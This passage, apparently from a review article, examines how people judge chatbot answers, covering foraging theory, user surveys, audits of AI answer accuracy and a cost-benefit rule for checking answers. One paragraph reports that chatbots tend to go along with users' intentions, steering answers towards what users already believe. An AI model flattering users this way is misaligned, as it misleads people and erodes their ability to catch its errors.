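The contrast with the web is less sharp than the hypothesis suggests, because searchers already relied on trust. A student who clicked the first of two equally promising results was partly trusting Google to have ranked them well. But the titles and snippets also gave the student some basis for overruling the ranking before clicking. With a chatbot, people can look for reasons to doubt the answer only after they have it.

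Capra and Arguello's interviews suggest that trust in search engines may carry over to chatbots. The chatbot in their study was an OpenAI model that had no access to the search results beside it and gave no sources, but several students assumed that it was summarising those results or drawing on the same websites. The interviews took place in March 2023, when the students had little experience of chatbots, and people may understand them better now. Chatbots that search the web have also become common, so the students' assumption is now sometimes right, and harder to correct when it is wrong.

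The students also judged answers by what they already knew. One found the chatbot easier to trust when it confirmed something they had already worked out. Another thought they should probably check its advice on shares, because they knew nothing about the subject, but was satisfied with its answers on osmosis and income inequality because these agreed with what they knew. Others said only that the answers made sense, or that nothing sounded absurd. These interview accounts don't show how often the students caught an error.

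Kim and colleagues looked more closely at which parts of an answer attract a reader. Kim, a doctoral student who knew a good deal about AI, spent two weeks in spring 2025 learning about a family of AI models for analysing proteins. Kim put 92 questions to a chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3 and kept a journal. In a written tutorial, a teacher uses bullet points and highlighted terms to mark what is important, so readers are drawn to them. The chatbot's answers had the same features, but there they were a poor guide to useful content. For example, one neat four-step study plan had unrealistic time estimates and too little detail to follow.

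Kim relied on prior knowledge instead, and thought it worth pursuing an unfamiliar point in an otherwise familiar passage, or a familiar term in an unfamiliar passage. When the chatbot listed several ways to use a model's output, Kim recognised "clustering" and asked for an example of it. These cues could also mislead. One suggestion seemed promising but was nonsense, which Kim discovered only after trying to confirm it elsewhere.

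Knowing about AI did not fully protect Kim either. The chatbot gave the wrong date for the end of its training data, and Kim believed it until the team analysed the transcripts. The study covers one person and a now-old model, so it does not show how often today's chatbots are wrong. Its finding about layout is more likely to last, because any chatbot can put a weak answer into tidy bullet points.

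If prior knowledge is the main cue that remains, people will have the most trouble judging answers when they most need them. Someone who knows that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor may notice if a chatbot puts it in the wrong class, but someone who has never heard of ACE inhibitors can judge the answer only by its wording.

### Growing information instead of gathering it

Azzopardi and Roegiest compare the move from search to chatbots to the shift from hunting and gathering to agriculture. Instead of moving between patches of information, the user picks a chatbot or another AI tool, as a farmer picks a plot, then plants a prompt and works on the response.

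The main example is a researcher who wants an article on the laws of information retrieval. The researcher asks for a list ("seeding"), then for a description of each law with citations ("growing"), and then for shorter descriptions ("pruning"). They correct a formula the AI got wrong ("weeding") and supply a paper it missed ("fertilizing"). Finally, they ask for a prompt that would produce a similar result next time ("seed-making"). A forager would have to find each law, read about it and write the summary alone.

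Azzopardi and Roegiest offer this as a perspective, supported by examples from other studies, and do not test it against foraging theory. They call farming and foraging complementary, and say that in both, people seek the most information per unit of effort. They also accept that farming has diminishing returns. The basic principle of foraging theory therefore still applies, and the open question is whether a farming account would predict different behavior.

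The simplest foraging models treat each source as fixed, so a person who needs the same kind of information again has to make the same effort again. People who can reuse their work are more like farmers, who can spend time once and benefit repeatedly. If someone takes ten minutes to perfect a prompt that then saves two minutes per use, they recover the time on the fifth use. People with recurring tasks should therefore put more effort into their prompts. They should also be slower to leave a chatbot that holds their files, instructions and past conversations, even if another gives better answers.

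Someone with a single question about ibuprofen has no such reason to put in effort first. They ask, read the answer and decide whether to look elsewhere, much as a forager would. For longer tasks, foraging theory includes part of the idea of putting in effort first. Pirolli and Card used the term "enrichment" for anything people do to make their surroundings more rewarding, such as filtering or sorting documents. A well-prepared prompt could count as enrichment, although it shapes new text instead of rearranging existing text.

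The farming comparison is most useful for thinking about errors. Azzopardi and Roegiest note that weeding probably takes much more effort than pruning, because users first have to find the mistakes. It is easy to see that an answer is too long, but a false statement may look like the true ones around it. If people put their effort where it makes the most visible difference, they will shorten and reformat answers much more often than they correct them. Foraging theory leads to the same prediction for anyone who judges sources only by relevance and time.

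Azzopardi and Roegiest are also more optimistic than Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour about recovering an earlier answer. They list reusable prompts as an advantage of farming because they can produce similar results later. But they acknowledge that two people who use similar prompts may get very different answers. Similar results are enough for another summary in the same style, but not for going back to check a particular number.

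By repeatedly refining an answer, users can also steer it towards what they already believe, and Azzopardi and Roegiest note that chatbots tend to go along with the user's intentions. Users may then trust the answer more because it says what they expected. This would make prior knowledge a less reliable cue, since the answer's agreement with their beliefs would partly reflect their own prompts.

### A survey in Germany and Israel

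Klein-Avraham, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Information Foraging With Generative AI*, used foraging theory to study a much larger group of people. They analysed online surveys of 562 people in Germany and 500 in Israel, carried out in August and September 2024. Most of the analysis covers the 413 people who used at least one of four AI tools (ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity or Gemini) several times a month or more. To apply the theory, the researchers matched its concepts to survey questions:

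| Concept | What the survey measured |
|---|---|
| Currency (what the forager gains) | Agreement that generative AI delivers comprehensible information and responds to users' information needs |
| Costs | Answers to three true-or-false questions about AI's limits, such as whether its answers are always true |
| Forager attributes | Number of tools used, frequency of use and knowledge of how AI works |
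| Breadth of diet | Number of purposes for which the person uses AI, from none to four |
| Choice of prey | The most complex of these purposes, with writing help and inspiration lowest, facts in the middle and science highest |

Regular users used AI for an average of 2.4 purposes, and 69% used it to find information about science. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar answers, and found four groups in Germany and three in Israel.

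| Group | People | AI is comprehensible (1–5) | AI is responsive (1–5) | Correct answers about AI's limits (out of 3) | Use AI for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Naïve Enthusiasts | 24 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 100% |
| Germany: GenAI-Savvy Abstainers | 94 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 63% |
| Germany: Cautious Skeptics | 21 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 52% |
| Germany: Passive Optimists | 20 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 40% |
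| Israel: Favoring Pragmatists | 132 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 76% |
| Israel: Reserved Experts | 56 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 73% |
| Israel: Skeptical Minimalists | 66 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 62% |

Klein-Avraham and colleagues highlight people who see large benefits in AI but know little about its limits, because these people were the most likely to use it for science. The German enthusiasts, for example, got almost none of the three questions right, and all of them used AI for science.

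Judging by the other groups, perceived benefits seem to matter more than knowledge. In Germany, the sceptics and the passive optimists also knew little about AI's limits, yet they were the least likely to use it for science. In Israel, the pragmatists and the minimalists knew nearly the same amount but used AI at different rates. In both countries, the group that rated AI as most responsive used it most for science, although the differences between the Israeli groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.119).

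The enthusiasts' 100% may partly reflect how the researchers counted. A person counted as using AI for science if they ticked at least one tool for that purpose. The enthusiasts regularly used 3.4 of the four tools on average, compared with about 1.5 or fewer in the other German groups, so they had more chances to tick one. The group was also small, with only 24 people.

In the full questionnaire, in the supplement to *Information Foraging with Generative AI*, the two statements used to measure perceived benefits appear in a set of statements about trust, such as "Generative AI technologies are reliable." The finding that people who see more benefit in AI use it for more purposes could therefore also mean that people who trust it more use it for more purposes. This fits Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour's suggestion that trust includes an expectation of value, but it does not test that idea,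 because the survey did not measure trust and expected value separately.

In a national survey of Americans by Zhang and Sreepada, people who were emotionally attached to AI tended to trust it more, and trust predicted how much they relied on it for information. These relationships were strongest among people who knew less about AI and saw more risk in it. The survey is described in the editorial of Media and Communication's issue *Exploring Engagement With Complex Information* (2026).

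Klein-Avraham and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their measures, which came from a survey designed for another purpose. Foraging theory is about choices between particular sources at particular moments, but the respondents described their general habits. The survey did not record how long they spent on a question, what else they could have read or why they stopped. The measure of costs is especially indirect because it captures whether people knew that AI can be wrong, not how long they spent checking or how much errors harmed them.

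The survey also can't show whether people relied on AI wisely. Someone who uses it for science every day might check every answer or none, and so might someone who gets all three questions about AI's limits right.

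## How reliable are the answers people are judging?

To know how much to trust a chatbot, people need some idea of how often it is wrong. As of late 2026, audits had found failure rates for AI answers ranging from about 5% to almost half. The rates vary because the audits test different products and questions and use different definitions of an error.

### Three kinds of failure

An AI answer can make a false claim, cite a real page that does not support the claim, or cite a page that does not exist. These failures can occur separately. For example, in December 2025, an AI Overview falsely named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it took place. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues found that only one of the pages cited in the Overview supported this claim, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

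A claim may also be true even though none of the cited pages mentions it. Someone who opens the links will then find no support for it, unlike in the boxing case, where the links could appear to confirm a wrong answer.

A toolkit from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union for assessing AI answers about news lists invented sources separately from misattributed ones. Invented sources are probably rare in Google's AI Overviews, which are written from retrieved pages. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) got text from more than 99% of the pages that Overviews cited, excluding social media. A chatbot that answers without searching has no retrieved pages to draw on and can make up a whole reference.

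### Do the cited pages support the answer?

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches in March and April 2026, using queries trending in the United States. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 separate claims, then compared each claim with the text of every page its Overview cited.

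| How the cited pages relate to the claim | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| They clearly support it | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| They support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at around 10:30 p.m. |
| They disagree with each other | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film |
| They contradict it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
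| They do not mention it | 7.0% | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are available on AXS |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 language model verdicts they examined, so most of the uncertainty comes from the pages the model was given. The researchers did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, which accounted for 14% of citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also failed the test only because the cited page changed before the researchers collected it.

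Only 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of Overviews had at least one unsupported claim because the average Overview makes about 13 claims. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 78% of Overviews with 13 claims would have at least one. The actual share is lower, so the unsupported claims seem to be concentrated in some Overviews, though differences in length explain part of the gap.

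Xu and colleagues rated the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. The sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all links on the first page of results. But people rarely give every link equal attention, and in experiments by Joachims and colleagues they strongly favoured the first. When Xu and colleagues compared the sites cited in Overviews with only the top link for the same query, the top link scored slightly higher (0.78 versus 0.74). Citing more credible sites did not make the claims in Overviews much more likely to be supported.

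Grossman and colleagues compared AI Overviews, ordinary Google results and the chatbot Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11,500 queries in December 2025. On average, 18% of the pages that appeared in either the Overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. Xu and colleagues found that about 70% of the sites cited in an Overview were also on the first page of results, but they matched whole websites rather than individual pages. The links below an Overview can therefore lead readers to material that the Overview did not use.

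Grossman and colleagues found that, for questions about American politicians, 11.4% of the rated sources in Overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search results and 15.0% in Gemini's answers. They conclude that AI search relies on less credible sources for these questions. But the difference is small for Overviews, and only about half of the sources had a rating.

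In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four early AI search products and found that about a quarter of citations did not support the sentence they accompanied, and that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. The 89% for AI Overviews looks far better, and some of the improvement is probably real, but the newer test is also easier to pass. Liu and colleagues required a sentence's own citations to support all of it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support for a single claim from any page cited in the Overview. If 89% of claims are supported and failures are independent, all the claims in a three-claim sentence will be supported only about 70% of the time.

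### Voting rules and news

Voting rules are a better test of accuracy than an audit of citations, which cannot show how many answers are true. Officials publish the rules, so researchers can check a chatbot's answers against them. The rules are also hard for AI to get right because, as States United's *AI and Elections* explains, deadlines and procedures differ between states and localities and change from one election to the next.

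The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products before the November 2026 midterm elections. NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), and *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the interim results. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

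On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. When the researchers asked the same voting questions in Spanish and English, 32% of the Spanish attempts produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones.

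Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI complained that an experiment was designed to elicit a particular response, but it appears to have been referring to a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates.

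Other election tests found more errors. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, May 2026) described a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study's 90% failure rate on elections also counts bias and poor choice of sources. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. Long answers such as voter guides have more room for error than an answer about a single deadline.

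In the largest study of news answers, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious problems with sources in 31% (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Only 20% had major problems with accuracy (EBU, 2025), so the 45% figure is a poor estimate of how often readers would have come away with a false belief. The EBU and BBC also found some improvement on an earlier BBC test, and the products have changed a great deal since the study came out in October 2025.

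People using search engines make mistakes too, so these rates don't show that people would do better without AI. When reporters asked chatbots about false stories for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

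### Right once and right every time

Most audits count how many answers are right the first time. People who use a chatbot every day also need to know whether it will still be right when someone repeats a question or words it slightly differently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 short tasks that most people can do, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks came in groups of four that required the same skill but differed in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Each model attempted every task six times.

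The researchers then calculated the chance that four of the six attempts, picked at random, would all be right. A model that gets a task right five times out of six scores 83% for a single attempt, but only 33% for four. The strictest measure requires 16 right answers, four for each of the four tasks in a group.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in four attempts | Right on all four attempts | Right on all 16 attempts in a group |
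|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's second and third columns are almost the same, so when it failed a task, it nearly always failed on every attempt, and asking again would rarely have helped. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often got a task right on one attempt and wrong on another, so asking again would have exposed many of its errors. Getting the same answer twice from a strong model is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right than a user might think.

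Small changes to a task mattered more. When one of the 12 best models failed at all in a group of four similar tasks, it usually had trouble with only one and got the other three right every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same task. Someone who had seen a chatbot get the other three right would have little reason to doubt its answer to the fourth.

These error rates don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that at least one model had failed, and the models could not search the web or use other tools. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On groups without images, the nine best models were right on all 16 attempts between 83% and 97% of the time.

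The study also suggests that people cannot use their own sense of difficulty to predict where AI will fail. In a larger set of candidate tasks, people did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found counting objects and reading text in pictures easy, but the models did comparatively badly at both.

Products that search the web can also be inconsistent because they may find different pages each time. Grossman and colleagues scored the similarity of two lists of sources from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top of the list. When they ran the same query twice, AI Overviews scored 0.69 and ordinary search results 0.86. After a trivial edit, such as changing "what is" to "what's", the scores fell to 0.49 and 0.74. Gemini scored only 0.52 even without an edit. When the sources changed more, so did the wording of the answer. Different pages can contain the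 same fact, so these changes don't necessarily make the answers less accurate.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of a person's 100 questions right. It gets two wrong out of 80 about settled facts, and eight wrong out of 20 about recent events or local rules. Its accuracy is therefore 97.5% on the first group and 60% on the second. Someone who assumes every answer is 90% likely to be right will be too wary of the answers about settled facts and not nearly wary enough of the rest. If they checked 20 answers at random, they would find two of the ten errors on average, but if they checked the 20 about recent events or local rules, they would find eight.

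Real errors also cluster by recency and topic, though less neatly. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that in Forum AI's tests, chatbots made factual errors in 26% of answers to questions that don't go out of date and 44% of answers about breaking news. The rate was 27% for questions about the economy and 45% for those about Iran and war powers. In AI Overviews, the cited pages supported 94.8% of claims about health, the highest share of any topic, though that figure is based on only about 74 Overviews. The person with the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril may therefore be asking about one of the safer subjects, and would be wrong to distrust the answer just because chatbots make mistakes about elections.

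Average accuracy also depends on how often people ask each kind of question. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app were about elections and voting. Even if Claude were wrong in a third of those, its overall accuracy would barely change, so someone asking when to register to vote couldn't use the average to judge whether the answer was reliable.

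People can tell when a question concerns a recent event or a local rule, but not when its wording will cause trouble. The hedges in an answer may not warn them. What they have learned about a product can also go out of date. Anthropic announced in mid-October that Claude would draw on an official voting database, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Someone who had learned that month not to trust Claude about registration deadlines may have been too cautious by election day.

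## When is checking an answer worth the effort?

Whether a chatbot's answer is worth checking depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, how long a check would take and how likely the check is to find the mistake. A user who knows only that the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time doesn't have enough information to decide well.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which documents to bring to an appointment at a government office. If the answer is wrong and they act on it, they lose an hour going home and coming back. Checking the office's website first would take three minutes and would probably reveal an error, but they might misread it or land on an outdated page.

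### The checking rule

The decision depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong (the earlier formula for final accuracy used *p* for the chance that it is right)
- *q*, the chance that a check catches the error if there is one
- *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer
- *c*, the checking cost

A check saves the loss only if the answer is wrong and the check catches the error. On average it therefore saves *p* × *q* × *L*, and it is worth doing when

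*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

In the example, *L* is 60 minutes and *c* is 3 minutes. If *q* is 0.8, the person should check whenever *p* is above 3 / (0.8 × 60), which is 6.25%, or one wrong answer in 16.

The table shows the average cost per question for someone who asks a chatbot many questions like this one and gets wrong answers 10% of the time. In the last two rows, 30% of the chatbot's answers include a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and the person checks only those answers.

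| What the person does | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Always checks | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Checks hedged answers, 25% of which are wrong | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Checks hedged answers, but the hedges are random | 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

In the third row, only 3.6% of the answers without a hedge are wrong, which is below the 6.25% threshold, so checking them isn't worth the effort. In the fourth row, 10% of answers are wrong with or without a hedge, so every answer is worth checking, and someone who checks only the hedged ones does worse than someone who checks them all.

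The rule assumes that a check never leads anyone to reject a right answer. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives a counterexample, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 plans how a robot should rearrange some blocks and then evaluates its own plans. Checking 100 plans would stop the robot from carrying out seven invalid ones but would also reject one valid plan. If rejecting a valid plan does no harm, checking is worthwhile when the harm from carrying out an invalid plan is more than about 14 times the effort of a check. If rejecting a valid plan is as harmful as carrying out an invalid one, that harm must be more than about 17 times the effort of a check.

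A check is also worthless if no result would change what the person does. Someone who is going to ask a pharmacist about ibuprofen anyway may gain nothing by looking up the chatbot's answer first. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested language models on 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. In 32 of them, the best choice was to skip the test. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models paid for it.

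### When skipping a check makes sense

In the earlier example, the chatbot gets two of 80 answers about settled facts wrong, and eight of 20 about recent events or local rules. With the same *q*, *L* and *c*, each check takes three minutes. It saves an average of 1.2 minutes for an answer about a settled fact and 19.2 for one about a recent event or a local rule. The person should therefore check all 20 answers about recent events or local rules and none of the 80 about settled facts.

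They will then accept two wrong answers, which would count as overreliance in most experiments. But checking all 80 answers about settled facts would take 240 minutes and save 96 minutes on average.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, separate two ways of judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the AI turns out to be right, while strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time is sensible to follow advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when that advice turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld compare only the accuracy of the person and the AI, whereas the checking rule also includes the effort of checking and the size of the loss if the answer is wrong.

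A low rate of checking therefore doesn't show on its own that people trust chatbots too much. Researchers would also have to show that people are mistaken about at least one of the four quantities:

- They think *p* is lower than it is, for example because they assume that answers about local rules are as reliable as answers about settled facts.
- They think *q* is lower than it is and skip checks that would have worked. Or they think it is higher, and accept an answer after a glance at a source that would not have revealed the error.
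- They underestimate *L*, perhaps because they don't know that a drug interaction can be dangerous.
- They overestimate *c*. Someone may expect to spend ten minutes searching a leaflet that has the answer under a clear heading.

Only the first mistake is misplaced trust in the chatbot itself, but all of them can lead people to accept wrong answers they should have caught.

People can estimate all four quantities correctly and still check too little if someone else bears the loss. Suppose the person with the appointment question is asking for a friend. If the answer is wrong, the friend loses an hour and the person loses five minutes apologising. With a 10% error rate, a check takes three minutes and saves the person an average of 0.4 minutes, but it saves the two of them a combined 5.2 minutes.

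Many people say they consider others when deciding whether to check an AI answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025 about why they double-check answers, allowing them to choose more than one reason. The most common reason was to be sure of the information for themselves (58.5%), followed by wanting to be sure before sharing it with others (52.2%). Another 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important or the stakes were high. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said their checking depended on the consequences of an error. One checked "if it really has to be correct", such as for a university essay. Because these are self-reports, they show that the stakes matter to people but not whether people check often enough.

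### The trade-off between effort and accuracy

Psychologists studied this kind of trade-off long before chatbots. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) simulated ten strategies for choosing between options, such as flats that differ in rent, size and location. They measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. The most thorough strategy weighted every feature by its importance and added up the results.

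Simpler strategies often did nearly as well. When some features mattered much more than others, picking the option that was best on the most important feature gave 90% of the thorough strategy's improvement over a random choice, with about 40% of the effort. But no simple strategy did well on every problem, so people would have to change strategy to suit the situation to get good results with little effort.

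To find out whether people do this, Payne and colleagues had 16 people choose between gambles, sometimes with a 15-second limit. With the limit, they looked at an average of 16.7 pieces of information, down from 35.0. They also spent less time on each piece, gave more of their time to the most likely outcome and more often compared the gambles one feature at a time, which had worked well under time pressure in the simulation. Their choices were worse at first, but by the second half of the experiment they were about as good as without the limit. Ten other students given 25 seconds mostly read faster and kept the same strategy.

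Accepting an answer unchecked, skimming a cited page and reading it properly are also strategies that differ in effort and accuracy. If people choose between them as they did between ways of comparing gambles, they should check more when a mistake would be serious and less when checking is slow. However, the gamblers could see all the odds and payoffs, while chatbot users have to guess how likely an error is. Payne and colleagues acknowledge in *When may adaptivity fail?*, a chapter of their later book (1993), that people may adapt badly when they can't judge a strategy's effort or accuracy, or when they know the right strategy but can't carry it out, for example because of stress.

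### Do people check more when it is easier?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) directly tested the effects of effort and reward. In five online studies with a total of 731 people, participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

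The first study varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy mazes, which people could quickly solve themselves, or in medium mazes, where the researchers had expected one. It reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, which were 50 squares wide. Tracing a path to look for a wall is much less work than solving a maze of that size.

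The explanation also had to be easy to use. When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than when it highlighted the path, and about as many as when it gave no explanation. The 15 people who saw another version, in which the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, accepted no wrong suggestions.

In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The fifth study measured how much of a 100-credit reward people would give up for an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. These were small sums, since 100 credits were worth ten cents at most.

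The results fit the checking rule well. Highlighting the path lowered *c*, turning it blue probably raised *q* as well, and the bonus raised *L*. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. They suggest that explanations failed to reduce it in many earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

These studies don't show whether people respond sensibly to *p*, because the researchers kept the AI's error rate about the same throughout. Participants had also practised with feedback, so they had seen the AI make mistakes. The researchers designed the explanations so that a wrong suggestion always came with a visibly impossible path, but a chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no such obvious error.

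### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld argue more broadly that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They consider it much less important whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached that answer.

Useful explanations have been compared to certificates in computer science, which make an answer easy to check even when it was hard to find. For example, it may take a very long time to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection in turn. A highlighted path through a maze is also easy to check. By contrast, suppose an AI wrongly decides that a film review is positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. These may all be real compliments in a review that ends by calling the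 film terrible. The highlights show what the AI relied on, but the reader still has to read the whole review to check the answer.

Even a good certificate, meaning evidence that lets a reader check a response, may answer only part of a question. If an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the reader knows that the route is wrong, but not whether the maze has a way out. To check which of three exits is closest, the reader needs the shortest path to each.

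The same distinction applies to the ibuprofen question. If a chatbot explains how ibuprofen and lisinopril each affect the kidneys, a reader who knows no pharmacology can't tell whether the explanation is right, however clear it is. But they can look up a sentence that the chatbot quotes from the leaflet with its section name.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments and sort them by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, including the maze research, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and already knew how the experiments had turned out.

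*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) defines a measure called error verifiability, which is how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Justifications that make every answer more convincing, right or wrong, would score badly even if people liked them. The paper also reports that rewriting justifications with outside information can improve the score without retraining the model.

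### Faster checks that miss more

Making a check quicker can also make it worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another used the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third used an explanation from a second AI, which the researchers had usually prompted to defend the answer.

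The table gives the average time per judgement. The next two columns follow from each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepted answers, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The last column applies these results to the appointment example, with a 10% error rate and an hour lost for every missed error. It leaves out time lost by rejecting correct answers.

| What people used to check | Seconds per judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Average cost per question, in minutes |
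|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% | 2.3 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 16% | 1.7 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 2% | 4.0 |

The AI explanation saved 20 seconds compared with the full article, but people caught only a little over half as many errors. Counting the time assumed to be lost to mistakes, the AI explanation takes by far the most time overall, and the paragraphs take the least unless rejecting a right answer wastes more than about ten minutes. On longer answers, such as lists and summaries, people with the full article tended to be more accurate than people with the paragraphs, though that difference could have been due to chance. People with the AI explanation did clearly worse on these answers than people with the article.

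Overall accuracy would have hidden much of this. It ranged only from 80.8% with the AI explanation to 85.7% with the full article.

### Do people know how likely an error is?

The most obvious objection to the checking rule is that people don't know *p*. Measured error rates vary widely between topics and products, and nobody has a figure for the particular answer they are reading.

Users can decide whether to check an answer with only a rough estimate of *p*, the probability that it is wrong, unless *p* is close to the threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile. Suppose someone would give up ten hours to avoid the harm from a wrong answer about ibuprofen, and a three-minute look at the leaflet catches 80% of errors. They should check whenever *p* is above about 0.6%, so they should check if they think the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, or even one in a hundred. If an error would waste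 only two minutes, a three-minute check is never worth it.

Errors in people's estimates are more serious when they go in a consistent direction. In the experiment with LSAT questions and jars of beans, Bo and colleagues found that, on some tasks, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer a question. AI advice made them more confident and much less likely to decline, even when it was wrong. Paying people for accuracy led to more right answers, consistent with the checking rule, but the advice still made them less willing to admit they didn't know.

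Well-written text may also give people the impression that someone has already checked it. Warren and colleagues showed eight AI users a chatbot answer labelled "high confidence". One took the label to mean "you double-checked, you verified" and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI explanations rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who had the full article, although the answers were equally reliable in both groups.

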